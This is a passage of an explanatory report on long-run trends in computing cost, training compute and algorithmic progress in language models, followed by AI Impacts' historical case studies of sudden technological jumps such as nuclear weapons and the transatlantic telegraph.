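Mollick (2006) quotes a description of Moore's law as "the only stable ruler" for companies and finds this odd because Moore revised the law after ten years. Nordhaus gives the revised doubling time as 18 months, but Moore's text says two years. Component counts are also an imperfect guide to performance. By Nordhaus's measure, performance grew 18% a year faster between 1982 and 2001 than Moore's law would imply.

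### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Moore noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster on the same power per unit of area. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out these relationships for the type of transistor that became standard. Engineers call the result Dennard scaling.

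Suppose a manufacturer cuts every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by 30%. Two transistors now fit where one did before, and each can switch about 1.4 times as fast. The energy per switch is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value and the square of the voltage to 0.49, so the energy falls to about a third. With 1.4 times as many switches per second, each transistor uses about half as much power as before. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors and run them faster without using more power or giving off more heat.

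In practice, the National Academies note, voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and power density kept rising even after voltages began to fall. Dennard scaling reached physical limits in the mid-2000s. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that voltage was hard to reduce below 1 volt and that the transistor's insulating layer leaked current once it was less than seven atoms thick.

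If the voltage in the example stays the same, the energy per switch falls only to 0.7 times its old value. A transistor switching 1.4 times as fast then uses as much power as the old one, and the two that fit in the old one's area give off twice its heat. Chipmakers therefore stopped raising clock speeds, which The Shape of Code dates to 2007. They kept adding transistors and used them to put several processors on each chip. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives the limits on power as the reason for this move to parallel computing.

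Moore's law therefore continued after one of its main benefits, the rapid speedup of single-processor programs such as Walker's, had ended. Programs that could divide their work among processors kept getting faster at nearly the old rate.

### The price of computing since 2000

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using prices and four benchmark scores for ordinary processors (CPUs). Progress slowed after 2005 and almost stopped after 2015. They chose both dates in advance, so their results show that progress slowed but not exactly when.

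The post-2015 figure averages very different results. The cost of computing still fell by about 11% a year on the benchmark that runs many whole-number calculations at once, but rose by about 15% a year on the benchmark that measures how quickly a single decimal-number task finishes. Coyle and Hampton also found that graphics processors (GPUs), which suit machine learning because they do many simple calculations in parallel, improved faster than CPUs in both periods. When they combined the two types, the growth rate after 2015 ranged from about 4% to 21% a year, depending mainly on how quickly they assumed users had switched to GPUs.

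AI Impacts had already reported a slowdown in 2017. Over the previous quarter-century, computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years. For the cheapest GPUs between about 2011 and 2017, a tenfold fall in price took 10 to 16 years. A second dataset gave 12 years, which matches Coyle and Hampton's GPU figure for 2015–2022. AI Impacts warned that it had looked for errors mainly where a result seemed unbelievable, so the remaining errors probably made the results look more plausible than they should.

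The most recent figures are for AI chips. Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the chips sold in each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%.

| Hardware and source | Period | Yearly growth in performance per dollar | Years for a tenfold gain |
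|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, Coyle and Hampton | 2000–2005 | 57% | 5 |
| CPUs, Coyle and Hampton | 2005–2015 | 23% | 11 |
| CPUs, Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | 3% | about 70 |
| GPUs, Coyle and Hampton | 2006–2015 | 39% | 7 |
| GPUs, Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | 21% | 12 |
| Cheapest GPUs, AI Impacts | 2011–2017 | 15–26% | 10–16 |
| AI chips, Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | 49% | 6 |

AI chips have thus returned to roughly the pace of the 1960s, but the rows are only loosely comparable. The older GPU figures are for one standard format of arithmetic, whereas Epoch AI's measure includes the performance of the specialised circuits that AI programs use. Epoch AI also uses peak performance from specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach. Its prices for Nvidia's chips include the company's large profit margin, while its prices for Google's are roughly what Google pays to have them made. A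 change in margins or market share could therefore alter the trend even if the technology stayed the same.

Progress in AI chips was also uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. A trend fitted to such a short period can suggest stagnation or a boom, depending on the dates chosen. These swings average out over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016, a doubling about every 1.7 years, which is the same as Epoch AI's rate since 2023.

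### Why training compute grew faster than chips improved

Training compute has grown far faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020 (90% interval of four to six), doubling every 5.2 months.

Most of the increase in training compute came from spending. Training compute is growing about 5-fold a year and training costs about 3.5-fold, so each dollar buys roughly 1.4 times as much compute as a year earlier, close to the 1.49 that Epoch AI found for chips. Measured in doublings, higher spending accounts for a little under four fifths of the growth and cheaper computing for the rest. If spending had stayed flat, training compute would have doubled about every two years instead of every five months.

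An older paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), gives a lower estimate of cost growth. It found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, spending would account for only a little over half of a fivefold yearly increase in computation. Each dollar would have to buy more than twice as much computation every year, which is faster than any of the chip records for this century.

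Another Epoch AI analysis uses data in which training compute grew 4.2-fold a year and splits that growth by physical cause. Each year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips, ran them for 1.53 times as long, and switched to chips that were 1.41 times as fast. The last figure doesn't measure how much cheaper computing became, because a faster chip can cost more. The other two reflect decisions about how much hardware to use and for how long.

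The steep growth in training compute therefore reflects rising investment as much as better engineering. The history of chips does not guarantee that budgets will keep growing, but they were still growing in November 2026, when Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

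### Exponential or faster than exponential

Kurzweil argued in 2001 that the growth rate of computing was increasing. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy through the twentieth century, and the curve bent upward even on a logarithmic scale. By his account, the doubling time had shrunk from three years early in the century to one year by its end. A curve with a shrinking doubling time gives much higher forecasts than an ordinary exponential.

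*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) extends Kurzweil's chart with a 2023 graphics card. The fitted curve, drawn by eye, implied a doubling time of 0.93 years and falling. On that curve, computing would be about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with about 10 times cheaper on a steady exponential. The post argues that studies of recent trends find slower growth because they cover only one technology as it passes through its S-curve. It adds that for a century, ten-year forecasts based on an ordinary exponential would have been consistently wrong, by a growing margin.

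Nordhaus's rates don't support that. An ordinary exponential that extended the old rate for ten years would have underestimated computing power per dollar by a factor of about 86 from 1945 and about 190 from 1985. From 1955, 1965, 1975 and 1995, it would have overestimated it by factors between 1.3 and 4.3. If growth accelerated smoothly, each period would have a shorter doubling time than the last, but Nordhaus's doubling times lengthened for three decades after 1955.

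Much of the upward bend in the long curve depends on how slow progress was before 1945, when the data are weakest. In Nordhaus's 2001 series, computing became slightly more expensive in those years, while in another series that AI Impacts examined, it became ten times cheaper every 20 years. Several of the long series also rely on Moravec's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

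Kurzweil's explanation fits only some of the accelerations. The one around 1945 coincided with a move from mechanical to electronic machines, but the one around 1985 came in the middle of the microprocessor era. Nordhaus stressed that the gains of those decades came from improving one underlying technology.

Readers of the 2023 post also raised physical objections. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, and erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy. The author replied that prices can fall through cheaper manufacturing even if chips improve slowly. That is true, but only down to the cost of materials and power, so cheaper manufacturing would not keep shortening the doubling time for long.

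Epoch AI's figures for AI chips now provide some evidence on the forecast. They show that performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the 11 quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. A steady path to a tenfold gain by 2030 implied a rise of about 2.5-fold over that period, while a doubling time of 0.93 years implied a rise of nearly eightfold. Performance per dollar nearly doubled each year after mid-2024, which gives the faster curve some support, but a year and a half of that pace during a change of chip generation is weak evidence for a law covering a century.

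The record fits exponential growth with several changes in growth rate better than a single accelerating curve. Growth sped up around 1945 and again around 1985, slowed in the 2000s, and has been faster again for AI chips since 2023. Moore foresaw one such change by working out which source of growth was about to run out. In 2007, Nordhaus saw "no slackening of innovation" in computing, although the slowdown in CPUs had already begun.

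## Records of what more computing power and better algorithms achieved

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared computing power with performance in five fields that had records of both. They found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance, and that performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time computing power grew tenfold. Steady improvement therefore needed exponential growth in computing power.

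### Exponential computing power, linear improvement

For each field, Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power:

performance = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(computing power)

The slope *b* is the gain from a tenfold increase. The share explained measures how closely the data follow the line.

| Field | Measure of performance | Change per tenfold increase | Share explained | Data points |
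|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | Error in temperature forecasts 3 to 7 days ahead | −0.30 to −0.36°F | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and true shape, from 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | +43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

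The US government's weather forecasters increased their computing power by about 50% a year, or tenfold every five or six years. Each tenfold increase reduced the error in temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree. The error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

The returns diminish because looking further ahead or modelling in finer detail multiplies the computation required. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies. If each player has ten options per turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving their length, width and height multiplies their number by eight.

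The evidence is uneven. Few protein-folding teams reported how much computing they used, which left only five data points. The oil result covers one company and holds only after adjusting for drilling getting harder as the easy sites ran out. In most of the fields, a power law with a very small exponent fits the data nearly as well as the logarithmic line, so the records are better evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of an exact logarithmic relationship.

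A larger problem is that the regressions include only computing power, although algorithms improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues argue that the link is causal because engineers test it directly, for instance by giving a forecast model two hours to run instead of one. These tests show that more computing helps, but they don't separate its contribution from that of better programs. Thompson and colleagues also acknowledge that their figures include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power.

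### What each tenfold increase bought in chess

An Elo rating measures a player's strength from results against other rated players. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A player with a 242-point lead, the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power, has an expected score of 0.80. A 484-point lead raises it to 0.94.

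On the fitted line, a chess program's rating rises by 242 points with each tenfold increase in the positions it examines per second. The rating is about 1,800 points at 1,000 positions a second, 2,050 at 10,000, 2,530 at a million and 3,010 at 100 million. The same 242-point gain therefore takes 9,000 more positions a second starting from 1,000, but 90 million more starting from 10 million. Computing power in chess grew by an average of 38% a year, which at this slope would add about 34 points a year, while ratings actually rose by about 38 points a year.

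The Elo scale is logarithmic, so a linear rise in a chess program's rating is an exponential rise in its odds. Every 400 points multiplies the odds in the stronger player's favour by ten, so 242 points multiply them by about four. Measured in odds, chess programs improved by about 24% a year, more slowly than their computing power, which also grew exponentially. The weather record is better evidence of diminishing returns because a degree of error is a natural unit.

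*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) describes a change of equipment that helps show how much of the gain in chess came from hardware alone. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests to machines with four times as many processors, each twice as fast, and the average program gained 120 points. The line fitted by Thompson and colleagues predicts almost 220 points for an eightfold increase in computing power. Chess programs can't use extra processors with perfect efficiency, so the comparison probably understates the value of hardware. Even so, it fits Grace's rough estimate that hardware accounts for half of the progress in chess. Thompson and colleagues also cite a finding that a modern chess program on a 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue needed far more computing power to reach that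 level a few years later. The 88% is therefore better understood as the share of progress that accompanied growth in computing power than as the share that hardware would have produced with the old programs.

### Small gains and rare large steps in algorithms

Grace examined six areas: logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. The algorithmic gains mostly came in small increments, and progress was fairly smooth from year to year.

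Progress on individual problems was much more uneven. One of the logic tasks, Boolean satisfiability, is to determine whether any combination of true and false values makes a formula true. In competitions on fixed hardware, programs for this task improved by 5% to 15% a year overall, but some problems became much faster to solve while others became slower. In a separate set of records, the best program of 1994 had not solved one formula after more than 3,000 seconds, while a 1996 program solved it in 0.01 seconds. The researcher who compiled these records chose formulas to illustrate fast progress, and Grace warns that such after-the-fact selections exaggerate the usual pace.

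Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reduced this selection problem by drawing on 57 textbooks. They traced 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving the same problem, and counted a new method as an improvement only if its number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. Just under half of the families barely improved. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because a new method made a previously hopeless problem practical. The average family improved only 1.44 times after its first algorithm, so it went most of its history without progress, apart from one or two jumps.

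The gain from a better algorithm depends on the size of the problem. Suppose a method that needs *n* × log₂(*n*) operations for *n* items replaces one that needs *n*². With 1,000 items, the number of operations falls from a million to about 10,000, a hundredfold gain. With a million items, it falls from a trillion to about 20 million, a 50,000-fold gain. Someone whose data keep growing therefore gets more from the same discovery every year. Sherry and Thompson found that 18% of algorithm families improved faster than hardware for problems with 1,000 items, and 43% did for problems with a billion.

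Grace found smoother progress than Sherry and Thompson largely because the two studies measured different things. Sherry and Thompson's rule leaves out small refinements, which are most of what programmers do, and approximate methods, which are common in AI. Grace tracked whole programs, whose performance combines many changes. A whole program can improve smoothly even when its components improve in large steps, if no one component matters too much.

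### Algorithmic progress in language models

For language models, researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the training compute needed for a given result falls. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, using their scores at predicting text. They started from a known relationship in which a model's error falls as its size and its training data grow:

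error = *A* ÷ (effective size)^α + *B* ÷ (effective data)^β

The effective quantities are the real ones multiplied by a factor that represents better algorithms and grows at a constant rate each year. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). More compute contributed more than better algorithms did, accounting for 60% to 95% of the improvement.

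Ho and colleagues extrapolate to a saving of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, though they say they never saw one that large in their data. Halving every 8.4 months for nine years would give only about 7,400-fold. The larger figure draws on the combined estimates of their ten best-performing models, which imply somewhat faster progress. Their method assumes smooth progress, so it can't be evidence that progress was smooth. When they allowed the rate to change once, the rate differed markedly before and after the start of 2017, but not around the other years they tried.

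In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured capability with a combined score from 38 benchmarks instead of text prediction. The score works much like an Elo rating, with benchmarks in place of opponents. They assumed that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and they estimated the slope from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one method at several sizes. A tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. With compute held fixed, better algorithms and data added about 0.3 units a year, which is equivalent to reducing the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of six each year.

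The sixfold figure is very sensitive to the slope, which is how much capability rises with extra compute. If the slope is shallow, better methods must account for more of the progress, and it would take more compute to match each unit of capability they add. The slope for the Llama 2 models alone implies a fourfold yearly reduction in the compute needed, and the slope for the Llama 3.1 models implies a twentyfold one.

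Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold reduction in compute by removing them from small models one at a time. Most reduced the compute needed by less than half, and all of them together made training only about eight times as efficient. The team then trained two designs at a range of sizes: the LSTM, an older network that processes text one piece at a time, and the transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and underlies today's language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

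Extending those lines to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold saving from the transformer. A better balance between model size and training data, which researchers worked out in 2022, contributes another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The full reconstruction comes to 3,360-fold, well short of 22,000.

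The 352-fold figure depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, while the calculation uses a 2023 budget of about 10²². A small error in either slope would change the result greatly. Direct measurements over a limited range show that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the 352-fold figure is much less certain.

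Better data may also explain the missing gains. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data had contributed more than new methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models on combinations of public training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer methods cut it 3.7-fold. Combining the newest of both cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the two separate gains would suggest.

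Patel and Han's comparison began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest step in Gundlach and colleagues' account. Patel and Han also think their measure undervalues work on methods, because much of that work made very large training runs possible rather than making small ones cheaper. Selecting data carefully may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from text of mixed quality.

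Other work measures the cost of running models rather than training them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. When they restricted the data to models that anyone can run and adjusted for falling hardware prices, the price still fell by a factor of about three a year.

| Estimate | What became cheaper | Yearly saving | Stated range |
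|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training for a given text-prediction score, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training for a given combined benchmark score | 6× | 1–50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, on training | Training at growing budgets, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | none |
| Patel and Han | Training small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, on prices | Running a model at a given score, 2024–2025 | 3× | 1.5–6.8× |
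| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including later refinement | 10× | 2–50× |

The range for running costs comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which treats the similar rates for training and running models as agreement and pools them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers the similarity a coincidence, because running costs have fallen mostly through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. That objection is persuasive because distillation makes an existing ability cheaper, but someone must first train the larger model. Falling running costs are therefore weak evidence of how quickly the best models improve.

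Summaries for policymakers accordingly differ on how much less computing power is needed each year to reach the same performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a 2- to 6-fold reduction, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3- to 60-fold. Comparisons over short periods are especially unreliable. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the reduction over a year would be more than 200-million-fold.

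### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use ever more computation, chiefly search and learning, had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of the subject. In chess, deep search defeated programs built around human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook those based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. The same later happened in Go and computer vision.

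The explanation starts with the falling cost of computation. Computing power barely changes over the few years of a typical research project, so adding expert knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program. Over a longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that depend on their designers' knowledge. Researchers find the lesson bitter because their own insights help at first but later hold the program back.

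The main objection is that general methods also depend on human ingenuity. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that image-recognition networks succeeded because people had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. Progress in language models supports part of this objection. An LSTM is also a general learning method, yet Gundlach and colleagues found that extra compute improved it less than it improved a transformer. People had to invent the transformer, and they also worked out how to select the data that made Patel and Han's models more efficient.

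The same experiments support Sutton on another point, because the most valuable invention was the one whose advantage grew with computation. His argument is more useful for choosing between known methods than for predicting when a better one will appear. It also relies on well-known successes chosen in hindsight, the kind of selection Grace warned about.

### Why uneven invention can look like a smooth trend

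In nearly all of these records, performance improved smoothly with computing power as long as the method stayed the same. The large steps came from changes of method, and even those can be hard to see in the overall trend. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the transformer reduced the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of about 7, with an interval from 3 to 46. That equals nearly two years of progress at the usual rate they estimate, a modest jump for the most important invention of the period.

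If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, part of its benefit arrived later, as developers trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers trained on growing budgets but with no new inventions. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue for years after the last important discovery, as long as training budgets keep growing, and slow when budget growth slows.

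## Case studies of sudden jumps in technology

The transformer advanced language models by about as much as two years of ordinary progress. Some other technologies have made far larger jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) is the most thorough attempt to count them. It was meant to estimate how often a technology leaps far ahead of its own trend, so that forecasters would have a starting point for AI before considering anything specific to AI.

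### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers began by gathering about ninety suggested examples from acquaintances, readers, questions on Facebook and Quora, and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. They also offered rewards, which Discover put at $50 to $500 for a strong historical example.

For each suggestion, the researchers looked for a measure with usable historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day for the cotton gin, or the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth. They excluded measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and measures nearly identical to ones they already knew had jumped. They dropped many suggestions for lack of data and never finished investigating around fifty. The final set had 38 trends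 in about 21 areas, ranging from building height to particle accelerator energy.

The size of a jump is the number of years by which progress arrived early:

jump = (new value − last value) ÷ (earlier gain per year) − years since the last value

In an example from AI Impacts, a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. An invention has now taken it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. Because the formula subtracts the waiting time, a technology that stagnates for a century and then catches up with its old trend shows no jump. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms.

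The researchers treated each trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and they reconsidered the earlier rate at every new data point. After two surprisingly large gains in a row, they generally accepted the faster pace as the new trend. They recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". One researcher then labelled a jump "robust" if it was a clear departure from an established trend. This judgement matters a lot because, when the earlier data points are few and scattered, a new one will often land far from any line drawn through them.

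### The nuclear example

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives ratings of about 0.5 to 2 for the thousand years before nuclear weapons, and about 4,500 for Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945.

The size of the leap in years depends on how explosives had been improving. They had gone from 0.5 to 2 in 1,000 years, and the bomb took them from 2 to 4,500. If the old trend was exponential, explosives had doubled every 500 years. The bomb's 2,250-fold increase was about 11.1 doublings, so it delivered some 5,600 years of progress at once. If the old trend was linear, explosives had gained 1.5 units in 1,000 years, or 0.0015 a year. At that rate, the bomb's gain of 4,498 units would have taken about 3 million years, more than 500 times the exponential estimate.

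AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* assumes exponential growth and uses its own data instead of these round figures. It estimates the jump at about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 if the earliest gunpowder, for which the data are weakest, is excluded. The jump was therefore very large on any reasonable assumption, though its size is uncertain.

The choice of measure matters more than the choice of curve. AI Impacts also compared costs, in 2014 dollars per ton of TNT or its equivalent. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Building one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs that existed by 1946. By this measure, the first nuclear weapons were no improvement. The comparison is rough because the conventional figure covers only the explosive, not the rest of the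 bomb, and AI Impacts had no long series of prices for comparison. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* also finds comparable costs during the war, but estimates that nuclear bombing became about ten times cheaper than firebombing by 1950, when the stockpile had passed 100 weapons.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a possible reason for the difference. People try hardest to improve what they care about most, and they usually find many small improvements, so progress on the most important measures should be the smoothest. The argument is plausible, but cost per ton was not the only thing that mattered in 1945. A single aircraft could now destroy a city, and a forecaster who tracked only the price of explosives would have missed that change.

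### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress. They came from 63 events, since one event can cause jumps in several measures. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
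| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
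| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

None of the ten cases is a computing technology. Several happened more because someone wanted to build something extreme than because of a discovery. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The German army's Paris Gun threw shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and wore out its barrels. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

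Some famous inventions produced little or no clear jump. Deaths from syphilis in the United States were already falling fast before doctors could use penicillin widely. Eli Whitney's cotton gin produced a jump of at most 10 to 25 years' progress, and the data are doubtful. After the printing press arrived, book production began a lasting period of faster growth, with its doubling time falling from 104 years to 43, but the records are too coarse to establish a robust jump. Telecommunications is the closest of these cases to computing. Its main measure, the product of a link's capacity and its length, shows no jump of even ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015, a period that includes the arrival of radio, satellites and optical fibre.

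Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large robust jump, and 53% had a jump of some kind. AI Impacts gives the average rate of large robust jumps as 0.1% per trend per year, or about 0.02% if the years of all the trends are pooled. The first figure is higher because it averages each trend's own rate, so a short trend counts as much as a long one. For example, if one trend has one jump in 100 years and another has none in 9,900 years, the average of their yearly rates is 0.5%, but the pooled rate is one jump in 10,000 years, or 0.01%. Some of the real trends start with thousands of poorly recorded years, so 0.1% is probably the better guide to modern technology.

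On average, about 14% of the progress in a trend came from large robust jumps. These jumps can account for that much, despite occurring at a rate of only 0.1% a year, because each one delivers at least a century of progress.

### Jumps and changes of slope

Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Growth in the airspeed record went from 16 mph a year to 129 mph a year after the Fairey Delta 2 flew in 1956. Grace infers that further fast progress is much more likely after a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that someone should check.

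Part of the coincidence may come from the way AI Impacts measured jumps. Suppose a measure gains one unit a year, then speeds up smoothly to ten units a year, and the next record comes six years later. The record is 60 units higher, which is 60 years of progress at the old rate, so the formula gives a jump of 54 years. The growth rate changed smoothly, but the data were too sparse to distinguish this from a sudden step. Grace makes a similar point about the pyramids. The more basic event seems to be a change in growth rate, and Djoser's pyramid is the first data point after it began.

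Fast growth after a jump can also stop. Egyptian pyramids grew from 62.5 metres to 146.5 metres tall in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. The steamship *Great Eastern* remained the largest ship by many measures for forty years. In both cases, the builders had made something larger than anyone else had a use for. A jump in AI is more likely to lead to further progress if customers would pay for it than if one rich sponsor made it for prestige.

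### How steady progress on one measure causes a jump on another

The transatlantic flight of 1919 is the clearest case of a jump without any sudden improvement in the aircraft themselves. Ships had held the record for crossing the Atlantic for centuries, and liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909. If it could have held that speed across the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a jump.

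The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could fly only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop Atlantic crossing takes about 1,600 miles. Aircraft speed and range both improved over the next 16 years, but the gains in speed didn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing because no aircraft could get across. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record jumped by that much at once because aircraft had been getting faster since 1903 but could only now fly far enough to cross.

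With the intercontinental missile, the threshold itself guaranteed a large jump. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can go far only if it goes fast. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with range *R* covers the ground at a speed of

√(*g* × *R* ÷ 2)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this comes to about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record before the missile managed 288 knots. So the first missile able to cross the Atlantic had to beat the record more than twentyfold, however gradually rockets had been improving. By the same formula, a rocket with a range of 200 miles, about that of Germany's wartime V-2, travels at around 2,400 knots. Rockets were already much faster than aircraft in 1944, but they did not yet count.

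People who followed only the transatlantic record had no warning of this jump, but Grace points out that someone following rockets could have predicted it. They would have seen rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds and could have worked out the speed at which a rocket would cross the Atlantic.

The same thing could happen in AI. Language models already write much faster than people, but in many jobs their speed is of little use until their work is accurate enough to rely on. Once it is, the time the job takes could fall abruptly, even if speed and accuracy had both been improving steadily. The programmers who felt in late 2025 that coding agents had passed such a threshold may have seen a modest example. These jumps are hard to forecast because nobody can calculate in advance how accurate a system must be before a hospital or a law firm will trust it, whereas the threshold for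 missiles was fixed by geography.

### Chess, image recognition, Go and protein folding

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump equal to ten years of progress. Progress in chess was so regular that AI Impacts remarked on a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress. Faster test machines introduced that year explain part of the jump, but a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, entered the rating list at the same time, and other lists also rose sharply then without a hardware change.

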